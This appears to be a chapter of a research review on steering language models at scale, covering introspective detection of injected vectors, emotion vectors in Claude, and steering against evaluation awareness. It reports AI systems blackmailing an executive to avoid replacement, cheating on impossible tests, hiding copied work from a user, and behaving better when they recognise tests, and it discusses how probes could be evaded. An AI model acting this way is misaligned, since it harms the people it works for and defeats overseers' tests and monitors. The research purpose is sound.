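Instructing the model to correct itself had a much larger effect. When the researchers told Llama 3.3 70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed it was going off topic, the share of responses with a restart rose from 7.4% to 31.7%, and the share with a successful restart rose from 3.8% to 14.8%. About half of restarts succeeded in both cases, so the instruction made the model try more often but didn't make it better at recovering. The effect was larger in larger models, which may only mean that they follow such instructions more readily.

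### Does recovery grow with scale?

McKenzie and colleagues tested only one 70-billion-parameter model, and they steered it earlier than the others, 41% of the way through its layers compared with 48 to 62% for the other four. Earlier steering leaves more layers in which to correct the disturbance, and they chose that layer partly because it showed the behaviour more clearly. Depth is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Gemma 2 27B, steered at 48%, restarted less than 1% of the time. But that result also counts against a steady rise in restarts with size, because Gemma 2 27B is three times as large as Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers say they can't separate the effect of scale from those of architecture and training.

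Counting explicit restarts also misses any silent recovery. The calibration hides it further, because a model that silently resisted a feature would need a stronger vector to bring its first attempt down to 30, and its restart rate would not reflect that resistance. Both the small models and the large one could therefore recover more often than these figures suggest.

The researchers see a parallel with the weaker effect of refusal vectors that Ali and colleagues found in larger Llama 2 models. Explicit restarts can't have caused that result, because Ali and colleagues measured the model's preference between two ready-made answers. Llama 3.3 70B visibly recovers 3.8% of the time, so it remains easy to steer, although *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* cites this recovery to support its prediction of a narrowing window.

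### Claude models that name an injected concept

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested directly whether nine Claude models could detect a steering vector. Lindsey told each model that researchers could inject a "thought" into its activations, then asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. To make a vector for a word such as "bread", he recorded the activations on "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He added the vector from just before the question until the end of the answer.

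A vector for bread makes a model more likely to write "bread" whatever the question, so naming the concept is weak evidence that the model noticed the vector. Lindsey therefore counted a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, claimed to detect a thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. At the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the model, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without a vector, the production models never claimed to detect a thought. The 20% figure comes from tests with 50 words, at a layer and strength Lindsey chose after trying many, so the rate for a typical vector is probably lower.

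Some failures show that a concept can affect the text without the model reporting it. In one answer, given with the vector for "ocean" added, the model denied any injected thought and then remarked that the ocean was calm. When the vector for "amphitheaters" was added at a later layer, the model first denied an injection, then wrote "amphitheaters" mid-sentence, commented that this was odd and changed its answer to yes. That reversal resembles a restart in Llama 3.3 70B, since the word was already visible in the text.

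To check whether the vectors simply made Opus 4.1 say yes, Lindsey asked it unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. The vectors didn't increase the number of yes answers. Random vectors triggered detection in only 9 of 100 trials, even at four times the strength that worked for concept vectors. When the prompt omitted the warning and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the concept.

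Opus 4 and 4.1 were the most capable models in the study, but among the other seven, more capable models weren't reliably better at detection. Post-training seemed to matter more. The base models claimed to detect thoughts fairly often even when none had been injected, and did no better than chance overall. Versions trained to avoid refusals did better than the production version in some cases and gave many false positives in others. Lindsey ran the tests before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they don't cover any later model.

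*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examines the effect of training more closely in open models, including OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers published a version from each stage of training. The base model and the version trained on example answers often reported a vector that wasn't there. False positives fell to about zero only after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. In Gemma 3 27B, features just after the injection point respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress later "gate" features, which otherwise make the model answer no. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also describes gate components that affect whether a model reports a change.

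### An injected vector or just something unusual?

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's test with 821 concepts on two very large open models. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen3 235B claimed to detect a thought in 53.9% of coherent answers but named the right concept in only 13.9%. For Llama 3.1 405B, the figures were 31.7% and 12.9%. Neither model claimed to detect a thought when there was no injected vector. Three quarters of the wrong concepts Qwen named were "apple", whatever the researchers had injected. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect a disturbance without identifying it, and that correct names come from steering's ordinary effect on word choice.

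Part of the detection rate probably reflects a tendency to say yes. Under strong steering, Qwen said in 29% of coherent answers that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. At the best layers, the detection rate still exceeded the rate of yes answers to all these control questions, so the bias doesn't fully account for detection.

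In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) ruled out the further explanation that the model reacts to a vector still acting on its answer. They steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed an earlier exchange with fixed wording, then removed the vector and asked the model about the injection. The model could rely only on what it had stored for the earlier tokens. With a plain question, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might have access to its earlier states, the injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%.

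In a separate test, this model could pick some of the injected concepts from a list of nine. With the most favourable prompt, it almost always identified programming but never cats or bread. Lederman and Mahowald object that a vector can make the model more likely to pick its concept from such a list without the model recognising anything.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) question what the models detect. In Lindsey's test, the model's state is unusual on exactly the trials with an injection, so a model could score just as well by recognising only that its state was unusual. They added trials that used the prompt, rather than an injection, to push the model towards a concept. Four open models often classified these as injections, even when instructed to distinguish the two. Similarly, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that their model did about as well when they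 falsely told it in the prompt that researchers had fine-tuned its weights. The evidence is therefore stronger for a general response to anomalies than for recognition of steering as such.

### Detection in smaller models

Tests on smaller models have mostly been negative. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, by Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), Llama 3.1 8B's apparent 97% accuracy at detecting injected vectors reflected a general shift toward answering "yes". At that setting, the vectors raised the logit of "yes" relative to "no" by 3.19 on questions about an injection and by 3.22 on questions whose answer is plainly no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater.

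However, the same model was up to 88% accurate at identifying which of ten sentences had received the vector, compared with 10% for guessing. It could do this only when the vector was added in the first few layers, and its accuracy fell to chance beyond layer 8. Researchers usually steer models of this size in the middle layers, so this ability would be of little use against ordinary steering.

In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) tested eight open models of 0.5 to 15 billion parameters and found that none could report better than chance whether he had altered its activations. A simple classifier that read the activations could tell with 75% accuracy in one model and 95.8% in another, so the information was present but the models' answers didn't reflect it.

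These failures, together with the positive results from 27 billion parameters upwards, suggest that detection improves with size, but the pattern may depend on how researchers elicit detection. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, ablating the refusal direction of Gemma 3 27B raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. Four other models of 8 to 32 billion parameters responded similarly. Chat training seems to discourage models from claiming to have internal states, so a small model might detect a vector and still answer no. The same prompt can also help one model and hurt another. The document that helped Qwen2.5-Coder-32B reduced the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 75.2% to 37.9%.

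### Training models to detect steering

In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven chat models to report an added vector and name its concept. They used 500 concepts for training and 121 others for testing, and included examples with random vectors and with no vector. They then checked whether detection made steering less effective in five of the models. They computed vectors towards a wrong answer for each of 150 factual questions and counted how often the model gave that answer.

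| Model | Detection, before training | Detection, after | Wrong answer under steering, before | Wrong answer under steering, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 24.2% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 33.0% | 42.6% |

Training taught the models to detect steering vectors, with no false positives in the main test. The larger model in a family learned better. After training, Llama 3 70B detected 86.9% of vectors and the 8B model detected 43.3%, but Gemma 2 9B outperformed both. Before training, Llama 3 70B detected only 1.7%, fewer than the 8B model, so size alone didn't provide the ability.

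All five models became easier to steer after learning to detect steering. Part of this increase comes from how answers were scored. At the highest strength, 55% of the original Qwen2.5 32B's answers were incoherent, so they didn't count as the wrong answer that steering was meant to produce, whereas the trained models stayed fluent and gave that answer. The training also raised Qwen2.5 32B's compliance with harmful requests from 1% to 23%, even without steering, and reduced Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on school mathematics from 82.8% to 13.0%. A slightly weakened version of the training preserved Gemma's ability to detect steering but restored its mathematics score to only 33.2%.

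The trained detectors also worked only on some kinds of vectors. In Gemma 2 9B, the detection rate was high for vectors that pointed in a similar direction to CAA vectors for the same concepts, but below 10% for vectors from methods whose directions differed more. A developer could probably steer such a model unnoticed by using one of those methods to compute the vector.

McKenzie and colleagues got a similar result when they trained Llama 3.1 8B on invented examples of off-topic answers followed by a correction. The model restarted more often under steering, but the share of restarts that improved the answer didn't change. Neither team trained a model to give correct answers while a vector was steering it towards wrong ones, so whether training can produce real resistance is still unknown.

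## Steering frontier models toward concepts, traits and emotions

Nearly everything known about steering closed frontier models comes from the companies that built them, mainly Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. In 2024 and 2025, they mostly tested whether steering could change what a model talked about or which answer it chose. In 2026, Anthropic steered Claude while it worked alone on longer tasks, and fairly small vectors changed how often it blackmailed someone or cheated on a test.

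### Claude 3 Sonnet and the Golden Gate Bridge

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) looked for nameable concepts inside Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. They trained three sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at the model's middle layer. The largest had about 34 million features.

One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers amplified it strongly enough, the model described itself as the physical bridge and mentioned it in almost every answer, according to the LessWrong post *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper*. Anthropic then let the public talk to *Golden Gate Claude*, a version of the model with this feature amplified, for 24 hours as a research demonstration.

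Steering with the bridge feature forced a topic into Claude's unrelated text, much as the wedding vector had done with GPT-2-XL. It also changed how Claude described itself, which can't happen in the same way in a base model because it has no fixed character. But the bridge was one striking feature among millions, so this kind of demonstration doesn't show how a typical feature would behave.

### A usable range and its side effects

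Five months later, some of the same researchers tested feature steering systematically in Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), using 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and political views. They added each feature's direction at nine strengths, with steering factors from −20 to 20. They measured capability with MMLU and with PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions. They measured bias with BBQ, which tests nine kinds of social bias, and with multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration.

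Accuracy on MMLU stayed close to normal at steering factors between −5 and 5 and fell steeply beyond that, in some cases until the model was unusable. All 29 features shared this range, which surprised the researchers, because in studies of small open models the usable range differed a good deal between concepts. The agreement in Claude may partly reflect coarse measurement. If the nine factors tested were evenly spaced, they were 5 apart, so a feature that began to do damage at 6 would look the same as one that began at 9. MMLU can also miss damage, as Raj's mathematics results showed.

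Within the usable range, many features had the intended effect, but some had effects just as large on other subjects. The table shows changes as the factor rose from −5 to 5.

| Feature | What changed | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Gender bias awareness | Gender bias score | +10% |
| Gender bias awareness | Age bias score | +13% |
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | Anti-abortion answers | +50 points |
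| Left-wing political ideologies | Anti-abortion answers | −47 points |
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | Anti-immigration answers | +21.6 points |

The immigration feature changed the immigration answers by only 3.9 points, less than a fifth of the abortion feature's effect on them. Researchers name a feature after the text that activates it, but Anthropic concludes that this text does not reliably predict what amplifying the feature will do. The gender feature, for example, was labelled as awareness of bias but made the model's answers more biased.

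Two features reduced bias with little or no loss of accuracy. Turning up "Multiple perspectives and balance" from 0 to 5 lowered the age bias score by 17% and the disability score by 7%, without lowering accuracy on BBQ. The overall bias score fell by only about 3%. "Neutrality and impartiality" also reduced bias in all nine categories, though possibly at a slight loss of accuracy.

The measurements are noisy because the researchers estimated each probability from only ten sampled answers. They also steered the user's question along with the model's answer, so a feature could have changed how the model understood the question. In preliminary tests on abortion and immigration, prompting, which doesn't require training a very large autoencoder first, had effects about as strong and as selective as steering with features.

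A much smaller model showed a similar trade-off. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) used feature steering to make Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini refuse harmful requests. The model also refused more safe requests and lost accuracy on tests of factual recall and reasoning. It never refused a question on those tests, so excess refusal didn't explain the lost accuracy. Feature steering could therefore damage capability in both a small open model and a commercial one, but the two experiments differ too much to show which model lost more.

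### Gemini and GPT-4o in 2025

*Steering Gemini with BiDPO* (2025) describes an attempt at Google DeepMind to make Gemini more truthful with steering vectors. Alex Turner, who had led the GPT-2-XL experiments, and his colleagues trained the vectors instead of computing them by subtracting activations. They adjusted each vector until adding it made the preferred answers more probable and subtracting it made them less probable. On the first versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro, the vectors raised TruthfulQA scores by more than 10% and left most capabilities intact. On the second version of Gemini 1.5, prompting for truthful answers worked much better than before. The vectors no longer outperformed it, and the team ended the project.

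The vectors still worked, but a written prompt had more effect on the newer model than on the older one, which left less for steering to add. Differences in training could explain this as well as differences in size, since both versions have the same name and Google doesn't publish their parameter counts.

OpenAI used steering mainly to find the cause of a behaviour. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues studied GPT-4o after fine-tuning on narrow bad data had made it misbehave more broadly. They compared the activity of SAE features before and after the fine-tuning and found several that corresponded to badly behaved characters. Amplifying one of these, the "toxic persona" feature, made the original model give misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models made such answers rarer. Chen, Arditi and colleagues reached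 a similar conclusion with persona vectors in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples also restored GPT-4o's normal behaviour.

### Extracting emotion vectors from Claude Sonnet 4.5

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of steering in a frontier model. The researchers worked at Anthropic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they returned to the earlier method of averaging activations over contrasting texts instead of using SAE features.

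They listed 171 words for emotions, from "afraid" to "worthless", and had the model write paragraph-long stories in which a character feels each one. With 100 topics and 12 stories per topic, this gave 1,200 stories per emotion. They averaged the activations over each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The vector for an emotion e is

vₑ = mₑ − m̄

where mₑ is the average over that emotion's stories and m̄ is the average over all 171 emotions. No text has to express the opposite of an emotion, because the other 170 emotions serve as the contrast.

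Some of the resulting vectors also responded to things that had nothing to do with emotion. To reduce this, the researchers ran the model on emotionally neutral conversations and found the directions u₁, u₂ and so on that accounted for half of the variation there. They then removed those directions from each vector:

v′ₑ = vₑ − Σ (vₑ · uⱼ) uⱼ

This applies directional ablation to the steering vector instead of to the model's activations. It made the measurements less noisy but didn't change the main findings.

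The vectors track meaning, not just emotional words. In one test, Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model a message from a user who had taken Tylenol for back pain, varying only the dose in milligrams. The strength of the emotion vectors just before the model's reply changed with the dose. The vectors respond to the emotions of users and fictional characters as well as to those of the assistant. The researchers stress that none of this shows that the model feels anything.

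### Emotions and preferences

To test whether the vectors affect choices, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote descriptions of 64 activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. They asked the model to choose between every pair of activities, in both orders, for a total of 4,032 comparisons. From the results they computed an Elo score, a rating used in chess, for each activity.

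They then steered half of the activities, adding a vector only at the tokens that named the activity. The "blissful" vector raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the standard Elo scale, an activity that had been chosen half the time would be chosen about 77% of the time after a 212-point gain and about 15% of the time after a 303-point loss. Across 35 emotions, the vectors that had correlated most strongly with the model's unsteered preferences also changed those preferences most when added, with a correlation of 0.85.

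This relation makes the result more convincing than a result from any single vector. A disturbance unrelated to emotion might change the model's choices, but there is no reason to expect those changes to be proportional to each emotion's natural correlation with preference. However, the added vectors were large, with a relative strength of 0.5 across several middle layers.

### Desperation and blackmail

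Much weaker vectors changed the model's behaviour in a simulated company. The model plays Alex, an AI assistant that reads the company's email. Alex learns that a new system will soon replace it, that an executive named Kyle controls the replacement, and that Kyle is having an affair. Anthropic designed the scenario to see whether a model would use the affair against him.

The final version of Sonnet 4.5 recognises this scenario as a test so readily that it doesn't blackmail anyone, so Sofroniew and colleagues used an earlier, unreleased snapshot. Without steering, the snapshot blackmailed Kyle in 22% of runs. Before steering it, they measured the activity of the emotion vectors on six versions of the prompt, running each version 50 times. The versions that led to more blackmail had higher activity in the "desperate" vector and lower activity in the "calm" vector, even before the model began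 its answer.

They then steered throughout the scenario and during coding tasks whose tests no honest program can pass. In one task, the model must write a function that sums a list of numbers, but the time limit is about a fifth of what Python's built-in function needs for the longest list. The test lists all rise in equal steps, so a program can pass by using a formula that gives wrong totals for other lists. The table shows how often the model chose blackmail and how often it cheated on this task. Steering strengths are relative to the average length of the residual stream.

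| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating on the list task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Desperate, +0.05 | 72% | 100% |
| Calm, −0.05 | 66% | 100% |
| Desperate, −0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| Calm, +0.05 | 0% | 0% |

Across seven coding tasks, the cheating rate rose from about 5% to 70% as the steering strength for "desperate" went from −0.1 to +0.1. It fell from about 65% to 10% over the same range for "calm". The pattern was similar in most of the tasks, so it didn't come from one unusual task.

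Scherbakov and colleagues used much larger relative strengths, 0.1 to 0.5, to make models of 8 to 9 billion parameters express a concept. This does not necessarily mean that Claude is more sensitive to steering, because the tasks are very different. Their prompts were neutral and had little to do with the concept, while the blackmail scenario already pushes Claude towards desperation. Claude also reasons at length before it acts, and a slightly more desperate sentence early on makes the next one more likely to be desperate too.

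The effect of steering also depends on the starting rate, as it may have for refusal in Llama 2. The rise from 22% to 72% is a shift of about 2.2 on the logit scale, and the same shift would raise a rate of 1% to only about 8%. The 50-point rise in the snapshot therefore doesn't show how much steering would change the product customers use.

### When the measured behaviour falls but the model gets worse

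The "angry" vector shows how a single score can mislead. Blackmail became more common up to a strength of about +0.025 and then declined. The transcripts suggest that extreme anger disrupted the model's planning. At +0.1, the model told the whole company about the affair instead of using it as leverage, which was no better than blackmail. Strongly suppressing "calm" often led to the same outcome.

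Suppressing nervousness also led to more blackmail, but here the model sounded confident and offered justifications, with few of the moral doubts it usually expressed even when it did blackmail. Adding either the "happy" or the "sad" vector reduced blackmail, so the effect doesn't depend only on whether an emotion is pleasant. These differences between vectors make it unlikely that the results come only from disturbing the model's activations.

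Steering didn't always leave signs in the text. When Sofroniew and colleagues added "desperate" at +0.05 in the list task, the model wrote calm, orderly reasoning and then produced a program that checked only ten numbers before applying the formula. Suppressing "calm" filled the text with capital letters and open talk of cheating. Human readers, and the judge models that most steering studies rely on, could notice the model's state in the second case but probably not in the first.

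The vectors that reduced blackmail and cheating, such as "calm", also had side effects. Adding "happy", "loving" or "calm" made Claude more sycophantic, while subtracting them made it harsher. In one test prompt, a user believed their paintings predicted the future. The unsteered model disagreed politely and suggested ways to test the idea. With "loving" added at +0.1, it encouraged the user to treat the paintings as a gift. With "calm" subtracted at the same strength, it swore at the user, said they were having a breakdown and told them to see a psychiatrist at once. Ong and colleagues found many side effects of this kind in Gemma and Qwen models of 4 to 12 billion parameters.

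### The reverse result in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic steered emotions again in Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, and found what looks like the opposite effect. The model's system card, the safety report Anthropic publishes at release, covers overly aggressive actions, in which the model does something destructive during a task. According to *Section 4b*, an online summary of the card, vectors for pleasant states such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" made destructive actions more common. Vectors for frustration, paranoia, and careful characters such as a perfectionist or an analyst made them less common.

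The proposed explanation is that steering changes how much the model deliberates before acting. Steering toward pleasant emotions made it think less, while steering toward unpleasant emotions or careful characters made it think more. Even without steering, the model's activations showed more positive emotion and less rigour just before a destructive step, so the effect is less likely to be an artefact of the added vectors.

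The two results can both be true because the failures differ. In the blackmail scenario, the unsteered model usually considers blackmail and rejects it, and desperation gives it a motive to go ahead. A reckless agent has no such motive and does harm because it fails to check what it is doing, so a relaxed state makes things worse. The nervousness result in Sonnet 4.5 fits this account, since suppressing nervousness removed the doubts that held the model back. But the models differ in training and probably in size, and the experiments used different tasks, so comparing them can't show that the effect of emotion vectors reverses as models become more capable.

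Sofroniew and colleagues suggest monitoring emotion vectors while a model is in use, and responding to strong desperation or anger with human review or an intervention that calms the model. But calming an agent built on a model like Mythos Preview could make it more careless with other people's files and systems. A developer would have to test the intervention on every kind of failure it might affect, not only the one it was meant to prevent.

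### From steering to monitoring

By the time of Claude Mythos 5, in June 2026, Anthropic was reading such vectors far more widely than adding them. The *System Card* (2026) describes probes for dishonesty, cheating, emotions and awareness of being tested, which Anthropic ran on every transcript during most of the model's later training. In one case, a probe for boredom flagged a coding agent that had found the finished solution in the project's history and copied from it without telling the user.

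Anthropic sometimes corrected training problems that this monitoring revealed, but it never rewarded or punished the model according to the probes' scores. Such training could teach a model to hide what the probes detect. Sofroniew and colleagues had similarly warned that training a model not to express negative emotions might only teach it to conceal them.

Anthropic continued to use steering in experiments on Mythos 5, alongside the probes. It reports that steering the model against "grader awareness", its recognition that its work will be scored, changed how it communicated in coding tasks. The company also steered the model against evaluation awareness to check its other safety results. It found that prompting still worked for a more ordinary problem. Mythos 5 was more likely than some recent Claude models to work around an impossible computer task, for example by inventing a missing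 email and sending it, and instructions in the system prompt reduced this.

### Steering as a safeguard in a product

The same release includes the clearest public case of a developer planning to steer a commercial model as a safeguard. Claude Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 for general use, came with protections against four kinds of request: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, copying the model by training on its answers, and work on building frontier AI models. For the last, Anthropic at first chose a protection that users wouldn't see.

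*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the original description. When the system detected such work, it would limit the model's effectiveness through methods such as changing the prompt, using steering vectors or fine-tuning a small set of parameters. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The description lists steering as one possible method, so it doesn't establish how many requests, if any, Anthropic steered.

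The design resembles the conditional steering of Lee and colleagues, in which a separate test determines when to add the vector. Researchers normally try to keep steering from reducing a model's capability, but here the goal was to reduce it in one field. The side effects found in every model that researchers have checked suggest that it would be difficult to limit the loss to that field, although Anthropic expected little other change in behaviour.

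Users objected strongly, and Anthropic withdrew the hidden safeguard within 48 hours. Flagged requests now go to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic explained that people can probe a visible safeguard to learn what triggers it, so it has to cover more requests than a hidden one and will block more harmless ones. thezvi argues that the hidden safeguard would still have done more harm, because any user who received an odd answer about machine learning could suspect sabotage. This objection applies more to steering than to refusal, because a weakened answer is harder to notice.

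Anthropic revised the system card on June 11, two days after publishing it. The revised card describes all of Fable 5's new safeguards as classifiers that route requests to another model, and does not mention steering. Golden Gate Claude, a one-day demonstration rather than a safeguard, therefore remains the clearest case of Anthropic steering a model that the public could use.

### Very large open-weight models

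Outside researchers can steer very large models if the developer publishes the parameters. Lederman and Mahowald added vectors to Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B in their tests of introspection. The vectors changed what both models wrote, so steering still has an effect at hundreds of billions of parameters.

The main obstacle to steering a model this large is running it. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes, which requires at least eleven graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Adding the vector takes almost no extra computation. The residual stream has 16,384 numbers per token, so steering one layer takes 16,384 additions per token, while the model performs roughly 800 billion operations. Researchers also need software that lets them change the activations partway through the computation, which paid access to a hosted model doesn't usually offer.

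Finding a steering vector can take more compute than using it. Computing a mean difference only requires running the model on a set of texts, but training an SAE requires a vast number of recorded activations. Anthropic lists this as a drawback of feature steering, along with the overhead of editing the residual stream while the model runs. Mean differences are therefore more practical for outside groups, and most of their work on the largest models uses them or similar vectors.

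Storing parameters less precisely lets individuals run large models on consumer hardware. *Gemotions*, an independent project, repeated the procedure for emotion vectors on Gemma4-31B, an open model from Google, using 171,000 stories about the same 171 emotions. At four bits per parameter, a model of this size needs about 16 gigabytes of memory, which fits on one high-end consumer graphics card. The rounding slightly alters the activations, so vectors from the compressed model may not exactly match those from the original.

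### One model at a time

Projects like this can test whether other models have similar emotion vectors, but they can't check the results on Claude, because nobody outside Anthropic can steer the unreleased snapshot used in the blackmail tests. Outsiders can't repeat the Gemini and GPT-4o experiments either. Readers have to rely on the scenarios, steering strengths and transcripts the developers chose, although the companies did publish some unflattering results, such as the side effects in Claude 3 Sonnet and the abandoned work on Gemini.

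Researchers also steered only a small, deliberately chosen set of concepts. The bias study used 29 features, fewer than one in a million of the features in the largest autoencoder. Sofroniew and colleagues computed vectors for 171 emotions but steered preferences with only 35, chosen to cover both strong positive and strong negative correlations. They chose to study emotions because these seemed likely to matter for Claude's behaviour. A random sample might include many concepts for which steering has little effect, as it did in small open models.

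These experiments also differ in more than model size. Between Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic switched from SAE features to mean differences, from the steering factor to relative strength, and from multiple-choice questions to long tasks. It doesn't disclose either model's parameter count. Lindsey's tests of nine Claude models come closest to a comparison, but they measured whether the models detected a vector, not how far it changed their behaviour. Anthropic could fill much of this gap by computing vectors for the same emotions in the small, medium and large models of one Claude generation, adding them at equal relative strength, and reporting the results on the logit scale.

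## Steering used to test frontier models that recognise tests

Developers test a model before release by putting it in invented situations, such as the blackmail scenario that Sofroniew and colleagues used. If the model recognises the test and behaves better because of it, its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it will do with real users. Fortune (2025) reports that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, couldn't rule out that this evaluation awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic withheld the full results of three families of scenarios because the model so often mentioned that it was in a test. Apollo had the same problem with Claude Opus 4.6 and didn't expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, according to a passage of the system card quoted in the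 forum thread *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*.

Steering may offer a way round this. Researchers subtract a vector for "this is a test" from the model's activations during the scenario, hoping the model will act as it would in real use.

### A model with a known right answer

To find out whether this works, researchers need a model whose behaviour outside tests they already know. Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026) built one for *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* by training a model to write type hints during evaluation but not in deployment, when real customers use it. Type hints are optional notes in Python code about the kind of data a function handles.

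The researchers trained the model in two steps to imitate how such a habit might develop naturally. They first continued its text-prediction training on two sets of documents about the model itself. One set described it as using type hints during evaluation but not in deployment, and the other described it as knowing that a certain cue always means a test. They then sampled many answers, kept those with the desired behaviour and trained the model on them, a method called expert iteration. The finished model wrote type hints more often in evaluation than in deployment contexts.

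Hua and colleagues computed their steering vector from the original model, before any of this training, when it had no habit of writing type hints. A vector from the trained model might have contained that habit, and subtracting it would then have removed the type hints without changing whether the model recognised the situation as a test. Steering with the original model's vector suppressed the evaluation awareness, and the model behaved during evaluation as it would in deployment.

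Because the target rate is known, this test can show whether a vector does too much or too little. Suppose the model writes type hints in 80% of its answers under evaluation and 20% in deployment. A vector that lowers the evaluation rate to 20% has worked. One that lowers it to 50% is too weak, and one that lowers it to zero has probably suppressed type hints directly. With a production model, nobody knows the target rate, so a change in behaviour doesn't show whether the vector worked.

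However, type hints are a harmless matter of style, and the researchers taught the model an explicit rule about when to use them. A model that learned to behave well in tests through ordinary training might not have such a simple rule. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) steered several open models without this special training towards and away from test awareness, and found significant effects on safety that differed from model to model.

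### Tests on three Claude models

*Tim Hua's Shortform* describes how Anthropic used steering to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it. The model had become more aware of tests during post-training, and SAE features related to evaluation, including one for AI safety, had become active more often. Anthropic's researchers steered against these features and against vectors from contrast pairs, such as one that labelled a scenario as fictional or real. The model then mentioned tests less often, but in some cases it also misbehaved more. According to a secondhand account, the rate of misaligned behaviour was roughly 8% with steering and 0% without it.

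Anthropic concluded that recognising tests had influenced some of Claude Sonnet 4.5's behaviour, even when the model didn't mention it. But the steered model was at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. This suggests that recognising tests made a fairly well-behaved model look somewhat better than it was.

Steering also made Claude Opus 4.5 mention tests less often but, unlike with Sonnet 4.5, had little effect on how often the model misbehaved. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5, but not Opus 4.5, on prompts resembling the scenarios in its safety tests. Hua tentatively suggests that Opus 4.5 therefore relied less on thoughts of being tested to remind it to behave well. He also notes that Anthropic steered only the middle layer and didn't eliminate the model's remarks about tests, so the steering may have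 been too weak to reveal an effect.

Anthropic steered every layer of Claude Opus 4.6 and used four vectors. Two came from the system prompts that Hua and colleagues had written to indicate evaluation or deployment, with the activations recorded in different ways. The third contrasted an AI "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation with a user" with one simply having a conversation, and the fourth contrasted a fictional scenario with a real one. As controls, the team used vectors from sentence pairs unrelated to alignment, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

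The team scaled each set of vectors by a single factor, so that a strength of 1 corresponded to the average length of the residual stream at the middle layer. They subtracted the vectors at a strength of 0.1, roughly the highest that kept garbled or otherwise odd output negligible. Steering at several layers with this strength has a larger effect than steering at one, because the residual stream carries each change forward. If the vectors at ten neighbouring layers pointed the same way and the model did not counteract them, their sum would be about as long as the residual stream itself.

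In Anthropic's automated behavioural audits, which put the model through many simulated situations, the vector contrasting testing with conversation reduced the model's remarks about tests and moderately increased misaligned behaviour. With this steering, Opus 4.6 misbehaved more often than Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did without steering, but less often than Sonnet 4.5. The other three vectors and the controls had much smaller effects on both measures.

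Across the vectors, steering mainly increased cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts. It had limited effects on the other tests, which covered blackmail, sabotage of research, framing someone for a crime, deceiving users and flattery. Anthropic also steered the model on questions about laboratory biology to check whether it was deliberately giving poor answers to appear less dangerous, and found no evidence that it was.

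The vectors based on Hua and colleagues' prompts had worked on the type-hint model but had little effect here, so a vector that suppresses evaluation awareness in one model may not do so in another.

### What a steered test has to assume

To treat steered behaviour as deployment behaviour, a developer has to assume that the vector stops the model from treating the scenario as a test and that it changes nothing else that affects the behaviour. If both are true, the model should act in the steered test as it would in the same situation with real people.

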